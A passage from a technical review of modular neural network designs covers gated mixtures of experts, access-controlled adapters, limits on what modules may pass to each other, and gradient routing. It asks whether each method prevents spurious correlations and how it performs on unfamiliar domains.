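Suppose there are two domains with no texts in common, and both experts have ε = 0.1. The first term is log 2 + 0.1 ≈ 0.79 and H is zero. For an equal mixture, JSD_λ = log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the bound is 0.1, the same as each expert's ε on its own domain. For texts from one domain only, JSD_λ is zero and the bound is 0.79. The additional 0.69, or one bit, arises because the system doesn't know in advance which domain a text will come from, and it is added once per text rather than once per word.

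The guarantee covers only mixtures of the training domains. In the workshops example, it would apply to any ratio of north-workshop to south-workshop requests. But a request for the screwdriver under the left-hand camera has zero probability in both workshops, so it has zero probability for every λ. The proof that training finds the gate also assumes that the optimization problem is convex, which is not true for a neural network.

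Cortes and colleagues tested the method on two opposite counting rules. Sequences in domain A go up by 1 at each step and those in domain B go down by 1, wrapping around after 100 numbers. They trained one expert on each rule, froze both and trained the gate on data from both domains. At every test mixture, the gated model had a lower loss than single networks trained on an equal mixture of the two domains. It also beat single networks retrained for each test mixture when each domain made up roughly 30 to 70% of the test data, but lost to them when nearly all the data came from one domain.

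Cortes and colleagues attribute the single networks' losses to contradictory training signals. However, the first step of a sequence reveals its direction, so a single network has enough information to follow both rules, and its failure may reflect its size or training. The gate also has an easier task, because each expert has already mastered its rule.

The gate described so far reads the complete text before weighting the experts, so it cannot generate text word by word. Cortes and colleagues trained a second gate that receives only the preceding text, using 5,000 sequences sampled from the first system. The second gate performed almost as well. About 3% of those sequences switched rules partway through, so the combined system sometimes produces sequences that neither expert was trained on.

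The method also worked on encyclopaedia articles, educational web pages and code. Three experts of about 1.6 billion parameters with a gate of 2.5 million had an average loss of 4.73 per token, compared with 4.83 for a single jointly trained network of the same total size. A small version with about 20 million parameters in total had reached 4.99. Such a small improvement from a much larger system suggests the large models were far from fully trained, so the comparison may not hold for well-trained ones.

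### Separate gates for reasoning and driving

*DeltaForge* (Wang, Poorsartep and Esfandiari, 2026) uses two gates so that parts from different models can combine, whereas a single gate that chooses complete models keeps each model's parts together. The base model is Alpamayo 1.5, a driving system in which a vision-language model interprets the scene and an action expert generates the vehicle's path. Five separately fine-tuned versions cover Chinese cities, Japanese cities, off-road cars, all-terrain vehicles and European highway trucks. The original model is the sixth option.

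Storing six complete models would be expensive. Wang and colleagues subtract the original weights W₀ from those of each version to get the changes Δ_i, and find directions U and V that capture most of the changes across all five. Each version then needs only a small matrix C_i:

C_i = Uᵀ Δ_i V

Mixing experts means taking a weighted average of these matrices, at almost no extra computational cost.

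The first gate chooses the reasoning experts using features of the camera image and a summary of the vehicle's recent speed, acceleration and turning. The second chooses the experts for vehicle dynamics using the same motion data and the vision-language model's final internal vector. Each gate has six options, so together they can form 36 pairs, only six of which come from a single version.

Neither gate trains on domain labels. Instead, every expert attempts about 200 clips from each domain, roughly 1% of the data, and the experts' errors e_i become the training targets:

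q_i = exp(−e_i/0.3) / Σ exp(−e_j/0.3)

If three dynamics experts miss the true path by 0.5, 0.8 and 2 m, their targets are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. These targets measure competence more directly than anything the language-model gates above use, although the clips come from only six domains.

The first gate chose the expert from the clip's own domain 97% of the time, and the second only 40% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice. Wang and colleagues conclude that the dynamics experts are largely interchangeable. The low figure also means that domain labels would have given the second gate different targets than the errors did. For the first gate, the best expert almost always came from the matching domain, so we can't tell from its results whether it chooses by competence or just by domain.

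The combined system's average error over five seconds was 1.02 m, close to the 0.98 m of the six separate models and lower than the 1.11 m of one model trained on all the data. Both gates make one choice per clip. Switching experts at every layer raised the error to 1.16 m, and switching at every token raised it to 1.10 m. After training the gates, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the small matrices on the same clips while the gates mix them, so the experts are no longer trained strictly separately and may adapt to each other.

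### Allowing only permitted experts

Some experts should not run for a given user, even if they would perform well. For example, a company may want a coding assistant to use its private repositories, but each employee can access only some of them. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) train a separate adapter on each restricted domain and activate only the ones the user's access policy permits.

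Non-interference requires that if two training sets are identical in the domains a user may access, the resulting systems give that user the same distribution of outputs for every request, even if the training sets differ elsewhere. Blocking the forbidden adapters is not enough to achieve this, because a gate trained on all the data can leak information through its choices. For example, if the gate has learned from a secret project that two company names belong together, mentioning one could change which permitted adapters it activates.

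Tiwari and colleagues therefore propose three gates that need no training on the pooled data. If the user states the domain, the first gate looks up how well each permitted adapter predicted held-out text from that domain, which measures competence directly. Otherwise, the second gate converts the first part of the request into a vector and compares it with an average vector for each permitted domain. It raises the scores of domains with more training data, because a well-trained adapter can do better even if its domain is less similar to the request. The third gate speeds up this search by first finding the nearest group of domains.

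The third gate may fall short of the strict definition. It calculates each group's centre from permitted domains only, but it forms the groups using all domains, so a change in a forbidden domain could move a permitted domain to another group. FlexOlmo's optional tuning step raises a similar problem. It adjusts all the gate's vectors using public documents chosen by classifiers trained on private data, and removing an expert later does not undo its effect on the other vectors.

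Tiwari and colleagues report that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was 38% better on posts from Reddit communities and 44 to 62% better on code than with a model trained only on public data. The rule prevents any link to a forbidden module but not spurious links among permitted ones.

### Inputs from unfamiliar domains

Few of these studies tested their gates on domains absent from training.

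| Gate | What it sees in use | What the design forbids | Domains absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | One token's vector at each layer | Sharing private data | None held out |
| Morrison and colleagues | One token's vector at each layer | Changing the anchor expert | None held out |
| Singha and colleagues | One token's vector at each layer | Sharing private data | Several image benchmarks |
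| Cortes and colleagues | The whole text, or the preceding text in the second version | Changing the experts | New proportions of known domains only |
| Wang and colleagues | Camera image and motion, or internal vector and motion | Switching experts within a clip | Highway trucks in the US, and car parks |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Access policy, with a stated domain or the start of the request | Any influence from forbidden domains | Main results concern familiar domains |

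A gate has to choose an expert even when none fits, so its default matters. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of varied questions about pictures that belonged to none of the five owners' datasets, the public model scored 71.0 with the smaller language model, compared with 59.9 for DistMoE and 52.2 for FlexOlmo. Leaving the private experts off would have worked best, and DistMoE came closer to this because its gate gave the public expert more weight. In a similar test, Shi and colleagues removed FlexOlmo's news expert, which lowered the quality of generated news articles but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

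DeltaForge's default worked better in one unusual case. When questions about driving scenes came without motion data, the first gate sent 89% of them to the original model, and accuracy stayed at the original level.

DeltaForge also did well on a new dataset of highway trucks in the United States. The gate sent 90% of the clips to the European truck expert. The error fell from 8.99 m with the original model to 1.06 m, compared with 0.82 m for a model fine-tuned on the new dataset. In indoor car parks, where no expert had relevant training, the error fell only from 0.53 to 0.52 m. It fell to 0.41 m after Wang and colleagues added an expert trained on a different parking dataset.

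These tests show that a gate can recognise a new domain that closely resembles an old one, but not which features it uses. In the training data, a camera high above the road and a steady highway speed both indicate a truck, and both occur in the American dataset. An off-road truck would have the high camera without the steady speed, and would require the reasoning of one domain with the dynamics of another. Wang and colleagues give this combination as a reason for building the system, but none of their test domains includes it.

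## Limits on what modules may pass to each other

A gate determines which modules run on an input. Engineers can also restrict what the running modules pass to each other, which leaves fewer ways for spurious links to form. Some restrictions limit how many modules are active or how much information the interface carries. Others penalise statistical dependence between modules or control which data can change which weights. Most experiments train all the modules together, so they test whether a restriction keeps modules from adapting to each other, not whether it makes separately built modules compatible.

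### Limiting how many modules are active

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) divided such a network into modules with separate weights and states, and allowed only a fixed number of them to update at each step.

Attention determines which modules are activated. Each module computes a query from its state and compares it with keys computed from the input, plus one extra key computed from a row of zeros. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. A module with a large weight on the zeros takes in little of the input, so the network activates the modules with the smallest weight on the zeros.

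Suppose the input has a single element. The key for the zeros is zero, so its score is always 0. A module with a score of s for the real input therefore puts a weight of 1/(1 + e^s) on the zeros. The table shows four modules, of which two can be active.

| Module | Score for the input | Weight on the zeros | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.12 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.38 | No |
| C | −1 | 0.73 | No |
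| D | 1 | 0.27 | Yes |

Module A receives 88% of the input's value vector and D receives 73%. B and C keep their states unchanged. A and D then read from the states of all four modules in a second attention step, because an inactive module may still hold something useful from earlier.

Limits on what modules may pass to each other are meant to build in a separation that ordinary training rarely finds. To model k fully independent processes, a standard recurrent network would need (k − 1)/k of its connections to be exactly zero, which is 83% for six processes.

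In one test, networks read ten digits, waited through 50 blank steps and reproduced the digits. When the wait increased to 200 steps, the modular network still had a loss of 0.00, compared with 3.56 for an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) of the same size and 0.54 for a transformer. In another test, networks classified handwritten digits one pixel at a time, at a higher resolution than in training. On 19 × 19 pixel images, the modular network reached 73.4% with four of its six modules active, while the LSTM reached 52.2%. But the benefit depended heavily on the number of active modules, as the modular network scored only 43.1% with five and 56.2% with all six.

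A longer wait is a distribution shift but not an unseen combination, so a third experiment is more relevant to spurious links. An agent had to fetch an object in a room with distracting objects, and the test introduced kinds of distractor absent from training. The modular agent did much better than the LSTM, though no longer perfectly. Goyal and colleagues also point out that their shared decoder, which combines the outputs of all the modules, can fail in a new environment even if the modules do not.

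Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tested a stricter limit on image classifiers. They divided a layer into four or more modules and set all of them to zero except the one with the largest activation vector. An extra loss favours a clear choice for each image and balanced use of the modules across images. For two images that each select a module with certainty, this loss is −ln 2 ≈ −0.69 if the modules differ and 0 if they are the same, so sending every image to one module does not minimise it.

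With four modules, accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between the choice of module and the class was much higher, at 0.65 nats instead of 0.04 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Rossigneux and Haroun switched off each module and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes that mainly used it with the loss on all other classes. In the last hidden layer, the difference was 18.2 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when they did the same to blocks of an ordinary network. In the layer before it, the figures were 11.0 and 10.6, so the method added almost nothing there by this measure.

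Another version used the same extra loss but ran every module during training. Its modules specialised too, but they relied on each other and did worse when only one could run. Networks trained with one active module did worse when all their modules ran at once. Their accuracy fell from 58.1% to 53.5% with one divided layer, and from 59.4% to 36.2% with two. Modules that never run together in training can therefore interfere with each other when combined.

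The training and test images came from the same collections, so these results do not show what the modules respond to. A module that handles most of the dog images might respond to the grass behind the dogs.

### A shared workspace

In the recurrent design, any active module can read directly from any other. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues replaced these pairwise connections with a small shared memory in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021). At each step, attention scores determine which modules write to the memory's slots, and in one variant only the k highest-scoring modules can write. All modules then read from the slots. A slot's current contents affect what is written to it next, so the selection can change with the input.

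Communicating through eight shared slots scales better than pairwise communication. For 100 modules, pairwise attention computes 100 × 100 = 10,000 scores, while writing to and reading from the slots takes 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600. For 1,000 modules, the figures are 1,000,000 and 16,000.

The argument for better generalisation is that limited space encourages modules to specialise, and that modules reading from the same slots need compatible representations. In a car, for example, a warning about a child on the street should have the same effect whichever module produced it. Compatible representations may make modules easier to exchange, but they do not ensure that the shared information is reliable. Ten modules form 45 pairs, as in the coin example, while three modules writing at the same time form only three pairs. But training selects which three modules write, and a pair that matches by coincidence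 can lower the training loss as much as any other pair. Every module can read a spurious cue once it is in the workspace.

Goyal and colleagues mention that engineers could give modules compatible interfaces in advance, but their own modules learn a common representation by training together. The workspace is therefore a possible design for separately trained modules, but they give no evidence that such modules could use it.

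### Narrow and noisy interfaces

Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, wanted to combine robots and tasks that had never occurred together. Their simulated arms differed in the length or number of their links. A task module g_k receives the camera image or the object positions, and a robot module f_r combines its output with the state of the joints to produce motor commands:

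command = f_r(g_k(task observation), joint state)

All training pairs share the same modules. For instance, the module for pushing a block trains with every robot that practises pushing.

Devin and colleagues found that overfitting was a problem when they trained on only about three robots and three tasks. A robot module can develop a separate "receptor" for each task it was trained on, leaving it with none for a new task. They therefore limited the number of values in the interface and used dropout, which sets a random subset of those values to zero during training. Randomly skipping translation adapters has a similar purpose.

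A narrow interface alone is a weak defence, because a label for one of three tasks takes up only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Adding dropout means the label needs more space to survive reliably. If each value has a 50% chance of being zeroed, a label stored in one value is lost half the time, but a label copied into four values is lost only one time in 16. In a narrow interface, the copies use space that object positions need. Combining dropout with a narrow interface may therefore discourage receptors, but dropout also forces the network to store useful information redundantly.

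The table gives the average distance from the target over four test positions, where 0 is perfect. None of the pairings of robot and task appeared in training.

| Test | Correct modules, never trained together | Correct robot module, wrong task module | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-link arm reaching for the black block | 0.17 | 2.04 | 1.27 |
| Four-link arm pushing a block | 0.29 | 1.17 | 1.31 |

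In a third, less successful test, Devin and colleagues combined a module for a three-link arm with one for pulling a drawer sideways, and the arm could not do the task without further training. Starting from the combined modules, it then learned the task faster than an arm trained from scratch, even though the arm trained from scratch had an additional reward for reaching towards the drawer.

These results provide little evidence about whether the restrictions help. Devin and colleagues do not report how the same modules performed without the narrow interface or dropout. Coverage was also high, with 11 of 12 pairs in the training data for the black block and 8 of 9 in the other tests. If robots and tasks combined additively, like the grippers and objects in the earlier example, 6 connected pairs would have been enough for the black block and 5 for the other tests. The experiments therefore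 did not test the restrictions at low coverage, where they are most needed.

An engineer can restrict what kind of information passes through the interface, as well as how much. Attention already does this weakly, since Goyal and colleagues describe a key as a learned type that determines which inputs match a module's query. But training decides what a learned type encodes, so the type may still include the camera position. A stricter interface could accept only object names and coordinates measured from the table. In the two workshops, that would exclude the camera trace, but it would also exclude whether a cup is wet unless someone had thought to include it.

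### Messages from a fixed codebook

In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues limited modules to a fixed set of possible messages. Their method cuts each message vector into G segments, replaces each segment with the nearest of L code vectors, and joins the results.

Suppose a message has G = 2 segments and the codebook contains the L = 3 codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The message (0.9, 0.2, −0.7, 0.1) has the segments (0.9, 0.2) and (−0.7, 0.1). The nearest codes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the receiving module gets (1, 0, −1, 0). This codebook allows 3² = 9 different messages. With G = 15 and L = 30, there are 30¹⁵ different messages, so each can still carry up to about 74 bits of information.

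The codebook trains together with the modules. One part of the loss moves each selected code towards the segment it replaced, and another moves the segment towards the code. All modules use the same codes.

The codebook can remove small variations. If a change of camera turned the first segment into (1.0, 0.2), the receiving module would still get (1, 0). But a variation large enough to change the nearest code would change what the module receives. Training can also adjust the codes to preserve any cue that lowers the loss, including a spurious one.

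Liu and colleagues support the method with a bound. Let φ be any function of the message, such as the loss of the rest of the network, with an absolute value of at most α. The bound concerns the part of φ that comes from one particular message. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of this part over n training messages differs from its true average by at most about

α √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

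Without the codebook, the bound has m ln(4√(nm)) in place of G ln L, where m is the number of values in the message, and an extra term for sensitivity to noise. For 10,000 messages, m = 100, G = 15, L = 30 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.05α with the codebook and at least 0.20α without it.

However, the theorem assumes that the training messages are independent samples from the same distribution as the messages in use. It therefore covers new demonstrations from the same workshops, where the spurious link holds, but not a change of camera or task.

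Experiments under changed conditions provide more direct evidence. Models trained to predict how objects move in scenes with five objects did better with the codebook when tested on scenes with two or three. The codebook also raised the average score in all eight Atari games tested with a different starting frame. The paper counts six of these gains as statistically significant, but its table has only five p-values below 0.05. The score in Pong rose from 0.14 to 0.30, and the gain in Boxing had a p-value of 0.69.

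Liu and colleagues chose tasks in which modules exchange information that discrete symbols can describe, such as whether something blocks an object's path. Their results may not carry over to continuous quantities. In the braking example, suppose the codebook rounds distances to 35, 45 or 55 m. With the old estimator, the 45 m code covers true distances from 44.4 to 55.6 m, a range in which the drivers in the recordings had mostly not started braking. The braking model would therefore learn to wait for the 35 m code, which starts when the reading falls to 40 m. With the accurate estimator, it would brake 5 m too late, compared with 4.5 m without rounding. Rounding removes differences between readings that share a code, but not between readings on either side of the boundary where the code changes.

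### Penalising shared information

Instead of limiting the message, an engineer can penalise modules for producing related outputs. In *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a system from several copies of LLaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta. Each copy was fine-tuned with its own LoRA. One module processes every input and is supposed to learn what the domains have in common. A router also activates one of two specialised modules. A trainable output layer then combines the active modules' vectors to predict the next word.

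The training loss includes the mutual information between the general module's output H_I and the specialised module's output H_S:

I(H_I, H_S) = KL(P(H_I, H_S) ‖ P(H_I) P(H_S))

The penalty is zero only if the outputs are independent, which would leave no correlation between them for the output layer to exploit. But two modules that both understand the same text should produce related outputs, and the penalty applies to this agreement in the same way as to a coincidental correlation.

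Mutual information is also hard to measure. Calculating it exactly would require every possible input text, so Gendron and colleagues estimated it from batches of 16 examples. The estimate fell below 0.0001 during training, but the outputs remained correlated, and the correlation was higher at test time than in training. For two normally distributed values, a mutual information of 0.0001 nats corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.014, so the estimate probably missed much of the dependence. Gendron and colleagues suggest that all the modules still relied on a shared mechanism from pretraining, which is plausible for copies of one base model.

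They tested the system on two sets of reasoning puzzles, ACRE and RAVEN, written as sentences or symbols. The shifted tests included new combinations of shapes and colours and new arrangements of figures. The table gives the average accuracy over all eight shifted tests.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary fine-tuned model | 72.5% |
| All modules combined | 66.0% |
| General module alone | 71.5% |
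| Specialised modules without a general module | 64.5% |

The combined system beat the ordinary model on four of the eight tests but did much worse on ACRE puzzles written as sentences. The way the modules were combined seems partly responsible. On the unshifted version of those puzzles, accuracy was 65.3% with the trained output layer and 92.1% when each module made its own prediction and the system combined the probabilities. Each result comes from a single training run. None of these comparisons removes only the penalty, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown.

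### Choosing which data changes which weights

Gradient routing, a method from 2024, restricts training instead of the messages. It multiplies each gradient by a mask that depends on the data. For an example from domain d, the weights θ_j of module j change by

Δθ_j = −η · m_j(d) · ∂ℓ/∂θ_j

where η is the step size and ℓ is the loss. A mask m_j(d) of 1 lets the example change the module, and a mask of 0 prevents it. The stop-gradient in robot models is similar, but it blocks the same path for all data.

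Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed this into Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They aimed to confine hazardous knowledge to parts of a language model that a company could switch off for most users. GRAM adds a small group of units for each specialised domain to every feed-forward layer.

| Training text | Modules that run | Weights that change |
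|---|---|---|
| Virology | General weights and the virology module | The virology module, and the general weights less often or never |
| General | General weights, occasionally with one random module | Mainly the general weights |
| Unlabelled, in one experiment | All | All |

To see the effect of the masks, suppose the output for a virology text is g + v, where g comes from the general weights and v from the virology module. Both start at 0, and the correct output is 1. Ordinary training changes both equally and ends at g = v = 0.5, so deleting the module leaves half the knowledge in place. If the mask blocks every virology update to the general weights, training ends at g = 0 and v = 1. If it allows one such update in four, training ends at g = 0.2 and v = 0.8.

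Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, which trains a separate model without the hazardous text. They measured performance as the fraction of a full training run that a model trained on all the data needed to reach the same loss. A value of 0.5 means the loss equals that model's loss halfway through training.

| Model size (parameters) | Specialised data | Performance on a domain whose module is off | Rest of the model |
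|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million | Four topics in children's stories | Almost identical to a model never trained on the topic | As good as the all-data model on topics with an active module |
| 800 million | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, each about 0.25% of the general data | Nearly as low as with filtering | Close to the all-data model on general text |
| 50 million to 5 billion, in seven sizes | Domains making up 1% of the general data | Further below the all-data model as size increased | Close to the all-data model at every size |

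The growing gap in the last row is relative to an all-data model of the same size. Larger models with the module off were still better at virology than smaller ones. When Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter model on hazardous text, the knowledge stayed hard to recover, whereas a method that removes knowledge from a finished model was easy to reverse.

The rest of the model keeps working, probably because the general weights train mostly without the specialised modules and occasionally with a random one. The general weights can't depend on any particular module without raising the loss. Parović and colleagues' task adapters benefited similarly from training with many language adapters.

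GRAM's training used at most one specialised module at a time, but its virology performance was unchanged when all four ran together. Adding up four LoRAs worsened performance in every category. GRAM's result differs from that of Rossigneux and Haroun, whose modules interfered with each other when they all ran. One possible reason is that GRAM's modules make small additions to general weights that are always active, while theirs each replace a whole layer. The GRAM test measured each domain separately and included no questions that require knowledge from two domains.

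The masks also worked when some labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, GRAM isolated the specialised knowledge better than filtering did. Filtering treats unlabelled virology text as general text, while GRAM runs every module on it. The relevant module then learned far more from the text than the unrelated modules did.

Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. More importantly for spurious links, the masks control where the model stores a pattern, not whether the pattern is reliable. In the workshops example, if an engineer gave each workshop its own module, the north module would train only on demonstrations with the cup and would still reach for the cup when someone asked for the screwdriver.

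### Whether useful links survive

One objection to all these methods is that a restriction strong enough to block spurious links will also block useful ones. The copying test supports this at the extremes. When Goyal and colleagues kept the selection step but removed all communication between modules, the loss was 0.2 to 3.3 even at the training length, so the modules needed to exchange some information. When they allowed full communication without selection, the loss was 0.0 at the training length but 0.2 to 2.9 after the longer wait.

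Between these extremes, there was a range in which both problems nearly disappeared. The table gives the loss for a network with nine modules.

| Active modules | Wait of 50 steps, as in training | Wait of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The right level of restriction also depends on where it is applied. When Rossigneux and Haroun divided the first fully connected layer of their image classifier, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.2%, according to their table, though their text gives a larger loss. Dividing a later layer did not lower accuracy in the same comparison. They suggest that early features are still useful for every class, so allowing only one module removes shared computation. In Liu and colleagues' transformers, a codebook with eight segments raised accuracy on questions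 about pairs of objects from 76% to 88%. A single segment gave 80.5%, with much more variation between runs.

Even a well-chosen restriction needs suitable data. Suppose the engineer in the workshops example places a one-bit bottleneck in front of the part that moves the arm. In the original demonstrations, the camera position and the task both predict the movement perfectly, so passing either one gives the lowest possible loss. If training settles on the camera position, which is likely when its trace is stronger, the bottleneck keeps this spurious link and stops the instruction from reaching the arm.

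Now suppose she adds an equal number of demonstrations of the screwdriver under the left-hand camera. The camera no longer determines the movement, so only the task bit gives the lowest loss, and the bottleneck has no room for the camera. Without a bottleneck, the camera trace would still get through, and in the linear model from the first example, its weight after the first training step would be a third of the task's weight. The restriction therefore helps once the data contains a case that breaks the spurious link. But if the movement also depended on which of two shelves to use, one bit would be too little.

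Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring training loss to check whether a codebook is too small, because a restriction that blocks necessary information usually makes the training data harder to fit. But a restriction that is too loose leaves the training loss low, so detecting it requires testing on pairings left out of training.
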